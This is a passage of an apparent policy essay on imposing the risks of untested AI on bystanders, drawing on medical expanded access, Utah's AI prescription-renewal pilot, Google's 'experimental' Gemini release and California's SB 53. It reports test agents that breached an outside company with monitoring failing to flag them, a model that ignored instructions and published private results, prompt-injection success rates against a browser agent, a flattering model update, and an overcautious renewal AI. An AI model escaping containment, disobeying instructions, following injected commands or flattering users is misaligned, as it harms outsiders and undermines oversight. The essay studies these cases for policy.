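The incidents complicate the demand that developers test before release. Some tests have to let a model try dangerous things, often without the safeguards the public version would have. OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag the agents' actions. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring it uses on public versions. Neither case is a reason to test less, because without testing, customers would have used these models with even less known about them. But a developer needs evidence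 that its test environment is secure before it puts a model inside, and the outside companies that a breach could harm have more of a claim to that evidence than future users do.

They currently have little chance of seeing it. By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that cover developers' internal use of their models, but only California's was in force. It requires the largest developers to send regular reports on the risk to a state office, where a single adviser reads them. The reports are private, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices they describe. Transformer quotes one commentator who thinks the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't count as a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

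OpenAI did more than the law required in another case. An unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them publicly. The company withdrew the model from internal use, recorded its misbehaviour and improved its safeguards before bringing it back. But it waited at least ten weeks to tell the public. Alan Chan of GovAI, an AI policy institute, said in September that people can't completely trust developers to report on their own models' safety. The delay supports his point, although OpenAI did eventually report on itself.

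### Choosing users to protect everyone else

In several 2026 releases, developers chose their users to protect people outside the programme. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI limited GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research, to organisations it had approved. At the end of September, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now.

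These programmes differ from compassionate use in who bears the risk, though both give a small group something that nobody else can have. In compassionate use, a doctor requests an unapproved drug because the patient needs it, and the patient bears most of the danger. An AI developer restricts a model because the user might hurt others or let someone steal access to it. A hospital that desperately needs better security could therefore be turned away because its own systems are too easy to break into, which would make no sense in compassionate use.

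The developer therefore has to check who the users are, how they guard their access and what they do with the model, more than whether they understand the risk to themselves. Records of use mainly help the developer catch misuse early. A selected organisation can't release the developer from its duties to outsiders simply by signing a contract.

Restricted-access programmes can help bystanders directly. When a selected company finds a flaw in widely used software and reports it to the maintainers, everyone who installs the repair is safer. Other users stay exposed if the company repairs only its own copy. Developers should make reporting such flaws a condition of access, since access is restricted to protect others.

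However, restricting who can buy a model does not reduce the risk from the developer's own tests. Hugging Face would have been no safer if OpenAI had promised to sell its unreleased model only to trusted buyers.

### Whether anyone may impose a risk

Almost everything people do puts others at some risk. Someone who drives to the shop slightly endangers every pedestrian on the way without asking their permission. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom *Risk Ethics* discusses, asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates a person's rights. If no chance is small enough, nobody may drive, cook on a gas stove or keep a dog. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, who surveyed the debate in 2012, call this the problem of paralysis.

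A debate about consent depends on the moral line between endangering yourself for some gain and endangering someone else for the same gain. *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total results, draws no such line. That makes it a poor fit for this debate. Suppose a model saves a million users an hour each, and a criminal uses it to imitate a voice and steal one retired woman's savings. A million hours are probably worth more than her savings, so a rule that allows any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms would permit the release, even though she got none of those hours.

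Another solution is to say that people have a right against large risks but not tiny ones. The FAA's limits work this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), the agency tries to keep public risk from launches to a small fraction of the risks people accept in daily life, such as the danger to pedestrians from traffic. But *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* argues that this right can't be defended without a good account of where the line falls. The FAA set its current line partly for a practical reason, to bring it closer to the Air Force's. It once allowed 30 expected casualties per million launches for each of three hazards, 90 in all, and in 2016 it replaced this with 100 for the three together.

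The number 100 is useful because a company can plan around it and the public can object to it, even though nobody could derive it from a theory of rights. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) argues that a theory of risk has to respect the rights of both those who act and those they expose. A limit set by a public body is a reasonable way to do this if the body has some evidence about how large the risk is, but it has no such evidence for an untested AI model.

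### Bystanders who benefit

Developers can also reply that bystanders gain from AI. Pedestrians would be safer among better drivers, and patients may get better medicines from research they had no part in.

Hansson accepts benefits of this kind as a justification, but he starts from everyone's right not to be exposed to risk by others. He allows exceptions only when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can qualify, because drivers who endanger pedestrians are pedestrians themselves at other times, and most people are better off with cars and traffic laws than without them.

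Whether AI passes this test depends on how broadly one describes the system. Nearly everyone gains something from technology as a whole, so a developer could defend almost any release by pointing to general progress. It is fairer to look at the particular practice that creates the risk. The retired woman might gain from voice software if her bank used it to detect fakes, and if the bank or the developer repaid victims when it failed. Hugging Face makes its money from AI, but it wasn't part of any arrangement in which AI companies agreed to bear the risk of one another's tests. Companies could create such an arrangement, with shared standards for containment and a duty to warn each other quickly.

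This also means a developer can't weigh the harms and benefits in secret. Bystanders need to know how often a practice harms people like them to judge whether it works to their advantage.

### Paying for the harm

Finally, a developer could compensate the people it hurts. The philosopher Endörfer thinks compensation is likely to be a very important part of any compromise between banning useful but risky activities and simply allowing them. The developer wouldn't have to ask bystanders in advance but would have to cover their losses.

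Launch companies must already have insurance, or show that they could pay, for the largest loss to outsiders that the FAA reasonably expects. Under the eCFR, this includes any loss with a probability of at least one in ten million. The law caps the requirement at $500 million for claims by outsiders. Above the required amount, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Taxpayers, most of whom take no part in spaceflight, therefore carry part of the risk of the largest accidents.

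Insurance would also give AI developers a reason to test, because an insurer charges less for a risk it understands. But while the FAA can calculate how far debris will fly and how many people live underneath, nobody can yet list the losses that a new AI model has a one in ten million chance of causing. So an insurer might refuse to cover the model, or exclude the disasters that bystanders most need covered.

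Victims of smaller harms may also be unable to tell whose AI harmed them, whereas it is clear who launched a rocket that falls on someone. A woman who loses her savings to an imitated voice may never find out which model produced it, and the man's mother may never connect her fall with an answer on her son's screen. Developers could pay into a common fund for victims who can show that AI harmed them but not whose AI it was. The fund would help financially, but the family in Key Largo waited more than six years for a verdict, and no payment could bring back their daughter. For deadly harms, compensation can only supplement a limit on the risk, and nobody could afford to pay for an attack that killed a million people.

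## Does early access produce the missing evidence?

Compensation helps people whom an untested product has already hurt. Under the exchange view, later users are also supposed to benefit, by knowing more about the risk because others took it first. Doctors have given unproven treatments to tens of thousands of patients on roughly these terms, so we can check how often this produced the promised knowledge.

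### Plasma for Covid patients

In April 2020 doctors had no proven drug for people in hospital with Covid. For a century they had tried treating other diseases with plasma, the liquid part of blood, from people who had recovered, because it contains antibodies. The FDA opened a national expanded access programme for this plasma. The Mayo Clinic ran it, and more than 2,000 hospitals joined. By the end of August the hospitals had given plasma to about 94,000 patients.

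The programme quickly answered one question, how often patients had serious transfusion reactions. Doctors reported them in fewer than 1% of the first 20,000 patients. These reactions usually start within hours and doctors can recognise them, so the programme could count them without a comparison group.

Finding out whether plasma saved lives was much harder, because every patient in the programme received it. About 13% of the first 20,000 died within a week, and nobody could say how many would have died without plasma. Survival was also improving that summer as hospitals learned to treat the disease.

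The Mayo researchers could only compare patients within the programme. Those who got plasma within three days of diagnosis were less likely to die in the following week than those who got it later (8.7% against 11.9%). In a smaller group of 3,082 patients, 22% of those whose plasma was rich in antibodies died within 30 days, compared with 30% of those whose plasma had few. This second comparison was fairly good because doctors hadn't known the antibody levels when they chose the plasma, but the patients came from different hospitals and different months. Even a real difference could have meant that plasma with few antibodies did harm, rather than that plasma with many helped.

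The FDA authorised plasma for emergency use on 23 August, partly because of results like these. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. He soon admitted that he had confused a relative reduction in deaths with an absolute one.

RECOVERY, a British trial, randomly assigned 11,558 hospital patients to usual care with or without antibody-rich plasma. Within 28 days, 24% of patients in each group had died (1,399 of 5,795 with plasma and 1,408 of 5,763 without). The American programme had treated about eight times as many people as RECOVERY enrolled, without establishing whether the plasma helped.

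Convalescent plasma may work earlier in the illness, though treating more patients already in hospital could not have shown this. In a randomised trial of 1,181 American outpatients, 2.9% of those who got it soon after their symptoms began went into hospital, against 6.3% of those who got ordinary plasma.

The programme gave desperate people a treatment that seemed reasonable, and it showed that the treatment was fairly safe. But in the first weeks many hospitals couldn't get enough plasma for everyone who wanted it. If they had drawn lots, they would have treated just as many patients, and those who missed out would have formed a comparison group. This would have been difficult to organise in overwhelmed hospitals, though RECOVERY managed it by keeping its paperwork short. By June 2020 it had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

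### Bone-marrow transplants for breast cancer

Doctors had made the same mistake before, over a much longer period. In the late 1980s, some cancer doctors began treating advanced breast cancer with chemotherapy doses high enough to destroy the patient's bone marrow. They removed some marrow or blood stem cells beforehand and returned them afterwards. In early studies without control groups, the treated women lived longer than doctors expected.

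Insurers called the treatment experimental and often refused to pay. In 1993 a California jury ordered one of them, Health Net, to pay $89 million for refusing to cover Nelene Fox, who had since died. Most insurers then started paying. Women could now have the transplant without joining a trial, so the trials filled slowly. According to *False Hope*, a history by Rettig and colleagues, more than 30,000 women had received the treatment by the time studies showed that it didn't work.

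In one of the main trials, 32% of women in the transplant group were alive after three years, compared with 38% of those on conventional chemotherapy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the other trials found no survival gain either. A South African study did report excellent results, but inspectors later discovered that its lead researcher had falsified them.

The early results had looked good because doctors chose patients who were fit enough to survive the treatment. Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas showed how much this mattered by looking back at women who had received standard chemotherapy without a transplant. Those who would have qualified for a transplant lived a median of about 30 months, compared with about 17 months for those who wouldn't have.

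Early users of an AI system select themselves in a similar way. Someone who tries an experimental model in its first week probably knows more about computers than the average user and may be quicker to notice a strange answer. A low rate of harm among these people is therefore weak evidence about what will happen when people who know less about computers start using it.

### What regulators learned from expanded access

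The FDA allows about 99% of expanded access requests, so expanded access ought to produce a lot of data. Agency staff reviewed the decade from 2005 to 2014 and found that side effects seen in expanded access had led the FDA to put development on hold for two of roughly 1,000 drugs. This suggests that companies worry too much when they refuse to supply a drug, as they sometimes do, for fear that one death outside a trial will ruin its chances of approval.

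The figure also suggests that the reports seldom contain a clear signal. If a patient with advanced cancer dies three weeks after starting a new drug, her doctor usually can't tell whether the drug contributed to her death.

Data from expanded access occasionally help a drug win approval. In a 2020 paper, Polak and colleagues searched decades of American and European approvals and found about 50 in which regulators had considered evidence of effectiveness from such programmes. In roughly a dozen, it was the main evidence.

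One of the clearest cases is uridine triacetate, an antidote for people who have received too much of the cancer drug fluorouracil. More than 95% of the overdose patients who took it under expanded access survived. Of 25 earlier patients who didn't take it, 21 died. The difference was so large that the FDA didn't need a randomised trial, which would have meant withholding the antidote from people who would probably have died without it.

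Plasma and the transplants were different because any benefit was bound to be modest and many patients would have lived or died regardless of treatment. Early access can therefore reveal a recognisable harm, or a benefit so large that nothing else could explain it. Researchers need a comparison group to detect a small change in an outcome that happens anyway.

The Right to Try Act has produced even less evidence. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. That makes 21, or slightly fewer if some drugs appear in more than one period. The FDA did not use patients' outcomes to judge the safety of any of these drugs, and no company asked the agency to consider good outcomes.

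The FDA didn't set a deadline for companies' yearly reports until a rule took effect in November 2022, so the first entry in its public table covers more than four years. The reports include patient numbers and serious side effects, but the table gives only the number of drugs, so readers can't tell how many patients received them or whether anyone got better.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

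Utah has tried a more careful exchange, involving a product close to the one the man uses for his mother. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The agreement sets up a regulatory sandbox, which excuses a firm from some rules for a limited time while it operates under supervision and reports its results. Utah agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice for these renewals.

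The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, including blood thinners, antidepressants and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. A patient proves who she is and photographs an old label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, recent illness and other medicines. If something looks wrong, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any time.

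The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctors' supervision decreases in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out |
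| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Every month Doctronic must tell the state how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must include a random sample of cases with names removed. It must also report any harm to a patient's health that it learns of, log every decision the AI makes, and submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end. The state can cancel the agreement at any time for any reason.

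This is much more than most AI developers promise, but the agreement has gaps. It lists measures to track, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no threshold for moving to the next phase. The measures it adds for phase 3, patient satisfaction and renewal speed, would not reveal a harmful prescription. Users must be told that they are dealing with an AI, how the company will use their data and where to complain, but the required disclosures don't include what is known about the system's error rate.

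When the program began, little was known about how well Doctronic's AI could renew prescriptions. The company's proposal cited its own scientists' study of 500 online urgent-care appointments, in which the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is different from deciding whether a man with high blood pressure should stay on the same tablets. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises an article in JAMA Health Forum, called the evidence before launch limited and noted that no independent evaluation was planned. It also raised the concern that patients would lose a reason to see their doctors, who use expiring prescriptions to get people in for a check-up.

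### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April the board called for its immediate suspension, with 11 of its 14 members signing. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient's other drugs, side effects or illness may have changed, and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for years.

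The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that physicians were still approving every renewal. It invited the board to look at the data and help assess future proposals, but complained that the members had acted outside a public meeting.

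That was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, since a doctor reviewed every renewal before it reached the patient. It didn't settle the board's broader objection, which applies mainly to phase 3, when doctors would never see most renewals.

Two weeks later, the state office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, conceded that the safety of AI renewals "currently cannot be characterized with confidence", partly because the people who choose to use the system may differ from other patients. It also accepted that a missing medical record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats. The database the AI consults shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether her kidneys have since got worse.

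The office still decided against requiring full medical records. Around 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, so the requirement would exclude many of the people the service might help most. Doctors elsewhere often renew prescriptions in batches without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and note why any decline.

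The memo proposed stricter checks for several drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, for instance, the AI would have to ask about bruising, bleeding and planned operations, and send the case to a doctor if the patient reported any of them. The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice waiver removed and the cap lifted for these renewals. The agreement itself had preserved patients' right to sue, but a patient who read only the terms could have thought she had given it up.

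### The first five months

The state had earlier reported on roughly the first three months. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page said neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the cases where the AI and a physician disagreed as ranging from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

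In May the state published a data sheet covering five months. News reports have described its figures differently, mostly because one is easy to misread. In the wording that Human Progress reproduced, the AI recommended a refill in 72% of cases, and "at least one of two physicians agreed" in 97% of those. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* makes clear that the first physician to review a case agreed in only 91%. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second physician then reviewed the case.

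Scaled to 1,000 requests, the results look like this:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | Physician agreed this was needed | 193 |
| | Physician thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it, because it covered only the cases in which the first doctor had hesitated. If a second doctor had also checked the 655 approvals, she would probably have questioned some of them. A fairer method would send a random sample of all cases to two doctors who don't know the AI's decision or each other's. This would also show how often doctors disagree with each other. Without knowing that, it is hard to say whether 91% is good.

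The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new heart problem, the reviewer might never find out. Public Citizen, a consumer group, warns that in busy settings such reviews can turn into rubber-stamping. An approval rate of 91% could result from either a good system or tired reviewers. Adding a few deliberately faulty cases to the queue would help show which explanation is right.

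Too much caution was the more common problem. According to TechTarget, the state considers overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" and isn't rushing to reduce it. That seems sensible, although a patient who has to wait for an appointment may run out of tablets.

These figures all measure whether doctors agreed with the AI, which is useful for catching bad decisions early, but they can't show whether patients afterwards took their medicines more regularly or stayed out of hospital.

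### Where the pilot stands

The state has since started an independent review and set up a working group with the medical board. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later that year. Seven months into the pilot, physicians were still checking every renewal in advance.

The state has also changed the conditions for leaving phase 1. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once the system has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves. The state removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches).

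The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and the state can allow up to two more years. In early November, HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that Utah had kept the programme, though it didn't mention a formal extension.

Regulators have learned from the experience, even though the evidence about the AI is still thin. In one of Utah's newer pilots, Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams and gels. Nolla met the medical board before it got approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. For pilots of this kind, the state now asks for at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI before supervision decreases. A severe injury must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and puts doctors back in charge of every decision. Outside auditors also check the company's logs. These rules are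 stricter than the ones Doctronic started with for blood thinners, although acne cream is a lower-risk product.

### What 250 cases without a serious error would prove

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no serious error. We can use a simple calculation to see how much this should reassure us.

The calculation that put a model's error rate below 1% after 300 clean answers works for any number of cases. If the AI makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

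| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate still compatible, at 95% confidence | Per million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to about 12,000 serious errors per million, or 1.2%. The rule gives only an upper limit, so it would be wrong to report either that the AI harms 1.2% of its patients or that it harms none.

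A limit of 1.2% is enough for some decisions. If Utah let the AI handle the next 1,000 patients with a doctor reviewing each case soon afterwards, the state should expect no more than about 12 serious errors, and doctors could correct many of them before the patient had taken many tablets. That may be acceptable if people would otherwise go without their medicine. The same limit wouldn't justify serving a million people without review, because up to 12,000 of them could get a seriously wrong decision.

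The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, which is less likely under Utah's revised agreement because its threshold counts prescriptions, whereas the original counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use is "off the charts", with many people coming straight back for a second or third medicine. If 100 patients account for 250 prescriptions and the AI misunderstands one patient's kidney disease, it may get all of her prescriptions wrong, so the 250 prescriptions provide less evidence than 250 independent cases would.

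However, counting each group of medicines separately is an improvement. If the first 250 prescriptions had been mostly for vitamins and allergy tablets, the state would have learned almost nothing from them about blood thinners.

Reviewers also have to recognise errors. If they catch only half of the serious ones, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a serious error rate of 2.4%. Later patients also have to resemble the first ones, and the state itself doubts that they will.

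Phase 3 would make rare errors even harder to find. If the AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and made one serious error in every 1,000, it would make about 12 serious errors a year. Doctors who reviewed a random 10% of renewals would have roughly a 30% chance of seeing none of them all year. If they reviewed 5%, the chance would be about 55%. Sampling is a good way to notice that a system has become much worse, but a poor way to catch errors that were rare from the start. The state would do better to review every renewal of the most dangerous drugs and sample the rest.

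### Where AI could do better than medicine

The doctors giving plasma couldn't see how the same patient would have done without it, but an AI developer can send the same prescription list to two models and have pharmacists mark both answers without knowing which model wrote which. The developer of the man's model could compare it with the older one this way on 5,000 lists and publish the result before inviting anyone to use it.

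To learn how a model affects people's lives, the developer needs to compare real users with non-users. It could do this without refusing anybody for long. Suppose 20,000 carers sign up, and the developer admits 10,000 of them at random in March and the rest in June. If, during those three months, 200 relatives in the later group (2%) go into hospital because of their medicines, compared with 150 in the earlier group (1.5%), the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Software is often released in stages anyway, so the extra work is mostly choosing the order at random and asking afterwards what happened.

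Software can also keep complete records. A doctor who discovers that she has misunderstood a drug interaction can't remember every patient she has told about it. A developer with full logs can search for everyone who got the same wrong answer and warn them, then block the answer the same day. By contrast, the women who had bone-marrow transplants couldn't reverse the treatment when the trial results arrived.

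### Why it may not

Developers have had these tools for years, but users have seen little of the evidence they could produce. One reason is privacy. A company can't just publish what people tell a chatbot about their illnesses, and some users refuse to let it study their conversations at all. The records should be protected, but this leaves the company as the only judge of what they contain. Utah's newer pilots suggest a solution: outside auditors can read logs with the names removed, and the company can publish the counts.

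Changes to the model are a harder problem. After the five-month results, Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found it too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. That would help the patients it now turns away needlessly. But the physicians' 91% agreement rate comes from a system that approved only the easier 72% of requests. A version tuned to approve more would accept harder requests, on which the AI has no track record, so the count of clean cases for those requests should restart from zero.

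Many harms also happen outside the chat. A patient who starts bleeding after a prescription is wrongly renewed will call an ambulance and may never tell Doctronic. The company has to report harms it learns of, but that requirement gives it no reason to look for others.

Even a randomised comparison can measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did well in its trial with users. People may like an answer because it agrees with them, so their approval is weak evidence that the advice was sound. A medical pilot that tracks satisfaction and speed could miss unsound advice in the same way.

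Utah is in a better position than most to avoid this. It could randomly assign patients to start now or a few months later and, with their consent, match both groups to pharmacy and hospital records. The records would show who collected their tablets and who ended up in an emergency department, whether or not anyone complained to the company. The comparison might also show that ordinary renewals, which busy doctors often approve in batches, are worse than the AI's.

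## What does an "experimental" label change for the developer?

Utah decides when Doctronic's doctors may reduce their oversight, but a company that calls its own chatbot "experimental" usually decides for itself what obligations the label creates. In 2025, Google and a group of British parliamentarians disagreed about how extensive those obligations should be.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

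On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model and said it beat rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google published no model card. TIME reported that Google opened the model to its hundreds of millions of free users a few days later because the company wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

Google had made promises about releases like this. In 2023 it pledged at the White House to publish a report on every significant new public model, covering dangerous capabilities and the results of adversarial tests. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, report on them publicly, and explain what part governments and other outsiders had played. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google didn't answer when asked whether the British or American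 government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing card. Google had already run safety tests, she said, but this was an experimental release, meant to reach people in a limited way and collect their feedback. The card would come with the production launch. The evidence then came out in stages:

| Date in 2025 | What Google disclosed |
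|---|---|
| 25 March | Benchmark scores, but no safety results |
| 16 April | A short model card with a few automated safety tests and no results on dangerous capabilities |
| 28 April | A longer card with those results, mentioning outside testers but not naming them |
| June | A technical report, still without the testers' names |
| August | The names of three outside testers, and confirmation that the UK's AI Security Institute had received the model after its release |

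Google used the "experimental" label inconsistently. For its April *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company tested the March experimental model but called it "Preview". In May, it went back to calling the same model "Experimental".

On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments in an open letter (*Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025). PauseAI UK, which campaigns against rapid AI development, organised the letter. The signatories argued that the label "does not absolve Google of its safety obligations" and that a company has deployed a model if anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to define deployment this way, set a timetable for safety reports, name its outside testers and give the dates of their tests. Google said that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including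 by the UK institute (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025).

People accused Google of failing to test the model and of failing to disclose the results in time. The evidence that it failed to test is fairly thin. Google said from the start that it had tested the model, and the April card lists several kinds of test that it ran before release. But some of its confidence about the worst dangers of Gemini 2.5 came from tests of an older model, Gemini 2.0, as Google explained in the longer card. Google sets warning thresholds well below the level at which it considers a capability dangerous. If a model stays under them, Google assumes that models developed before its next round of tests won't reach the dangerous level.

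In Google's tests, 2.5 Pro reached the warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but not the dangerous level. Google's assumption held, though with a smaller margin than it had planned for. Google gave no dates for these tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it ran them before or after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted the policy expert Kevin Bankston, who said the April card might have been thin because Google hadn't finished testing or because it had decided to hold results back until the full release.

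The complaint about disclosure is stronger. People need test results while they are deciding whether to rely on a model, and for 34 days anyone could use this one without seeing any results on its most dangerous capabilities. Google's defenders can point out that its pledges to report set no deadline, and that a deadline on release day might make companies rush their tests, but users would still lack the results when they need them. Doshi's explanation doesn't help much, because an "experimental" label might excuse unfinished tests but doesn't justify withholding the results of finished ones.

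PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* draws a similar distinction. It accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks first, but of "explicitly" violating its promise to explain whether governments had taken part.

Other companies have used labels in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

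The man could not have learned even from the longer card how the model handles his mother's prescriptions. Google's safety policies cover medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, but the card combines all policy violations into one score and reports only how that score changed from an older model. Without the older model's rate, a reader can learn little from a 7% fall.

### A preview with its failure rate attached

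In August 2025 Anthropic invited 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan to try a version of Claude that could use their web browser. Such an agent can follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them.

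Anthropic published this high failure rate on the day it announced the pilot. It also blocked the agent from some risky kinds of website, such as financial services, and told users to avoid sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information. It wanted testers whose computers had no safety-critical role, and it planned to expand the pilot only as the safeguards improved.

Users still couldn't work out their own risk, because 11.2% is the share of attacks that succeed, and nobody published how often attacks happen in ordinary browsing. If one browsing task in 1,000 met an attack, for example, the attack would succeed in about one task in 9,000. The pilot was partly a way to find out what attacks look like in ordinary browsing. Anthropic also ran its tests in a mode where Claude asks for fewer confirmations, so people who approved each step may have been safer.

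The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, gave Anthropic credit for spending most of its announcement on the risks. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". If he was right, honest figures would help people avoid the product but wouldn't make it acceptable. They also couldn't protect a tester's colleagues, whose emails the agent might read or delete.

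In 2026 Anthropic opened the product to everyone on a paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, none of the attacks in the original test succeeded against its newer models, so it replaced the test with a harder one. With the full safeguards, attacks in the new test succeeded 0.3% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against Claude Opus 5. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the 11.2%, because both the test and the models had changed. Anthropic also ran the tests itself and never said in advance what rate would be low enough for a general release, only that it wanted to get "much closer to zero". Still, users could see what had changed between the preview and the finished product, which Google's users couldn't do in March 2025.

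Part of the difference is that Anthropic was testing a narrow product with an obvious weakness, while Google was releasing a general model with many uses. One failure rate isn't enough to describe a general model, but Google could have published the few rates it had.

### What counts as deployment in California

California now regulates the timing that Google and the parliamentarians argued about, at least for the largest models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning.

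Every developer of such a model must state its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report.

The Act never mentions the words "experimental" or "preview". To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition leaves out access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Applied to a new frontier model, it would probably work like this:

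| Release | Report required by then? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty hired specialists look for faults | No | They have access only to evaluate the model |
| 300 carers use it for a month while pharmacists check every answer | Probably not | The carers get some benefit, but the study is the reason for their access |
| Companies pay for a "preview" and build products on it | Almost certainly | They are buying it to use |
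| Anyone can open a free "experimental" version | Very likely | The definition doesn't depend on price, and most people come to get something done |

The Act doesn't specify whose purpose counts. A developer could argue that it opened a free model mainly to learn from users, even if the users only wanted help with their emails. One test is whether the company would still have released the model if it couldn't collect feedback. Google's wish to get its best model to more people quickly suggests that it would have released the model anyway. A company that wants the exemption should be able to show a limited group of users, a list of questions it is trying to answer, and someone who studies the results. Otherwise the exemption would cover almost any release with a feedback button.

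The Act also regulates models, not the products built on them. A browser extension like Anthropic's, which runs on an existing model, wouldn't need a new report unless the company had substantially changed the model. This leaves a gap for agents, because the extension lets a familiar model delete someone's emails.

A large developer has to summarise whatever assessments its own published safety framework calls for, so the Act doesn't directly require any particular test. If the framework lets the company rely on tests of an older model, its report can presumably rely on them too. The assessments concern only catastrophes, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Like most of the 2026 proposals, the Act leaves out ordinary harm to users, such as when a system misses a dangerous drug combination.

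Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may matter more.

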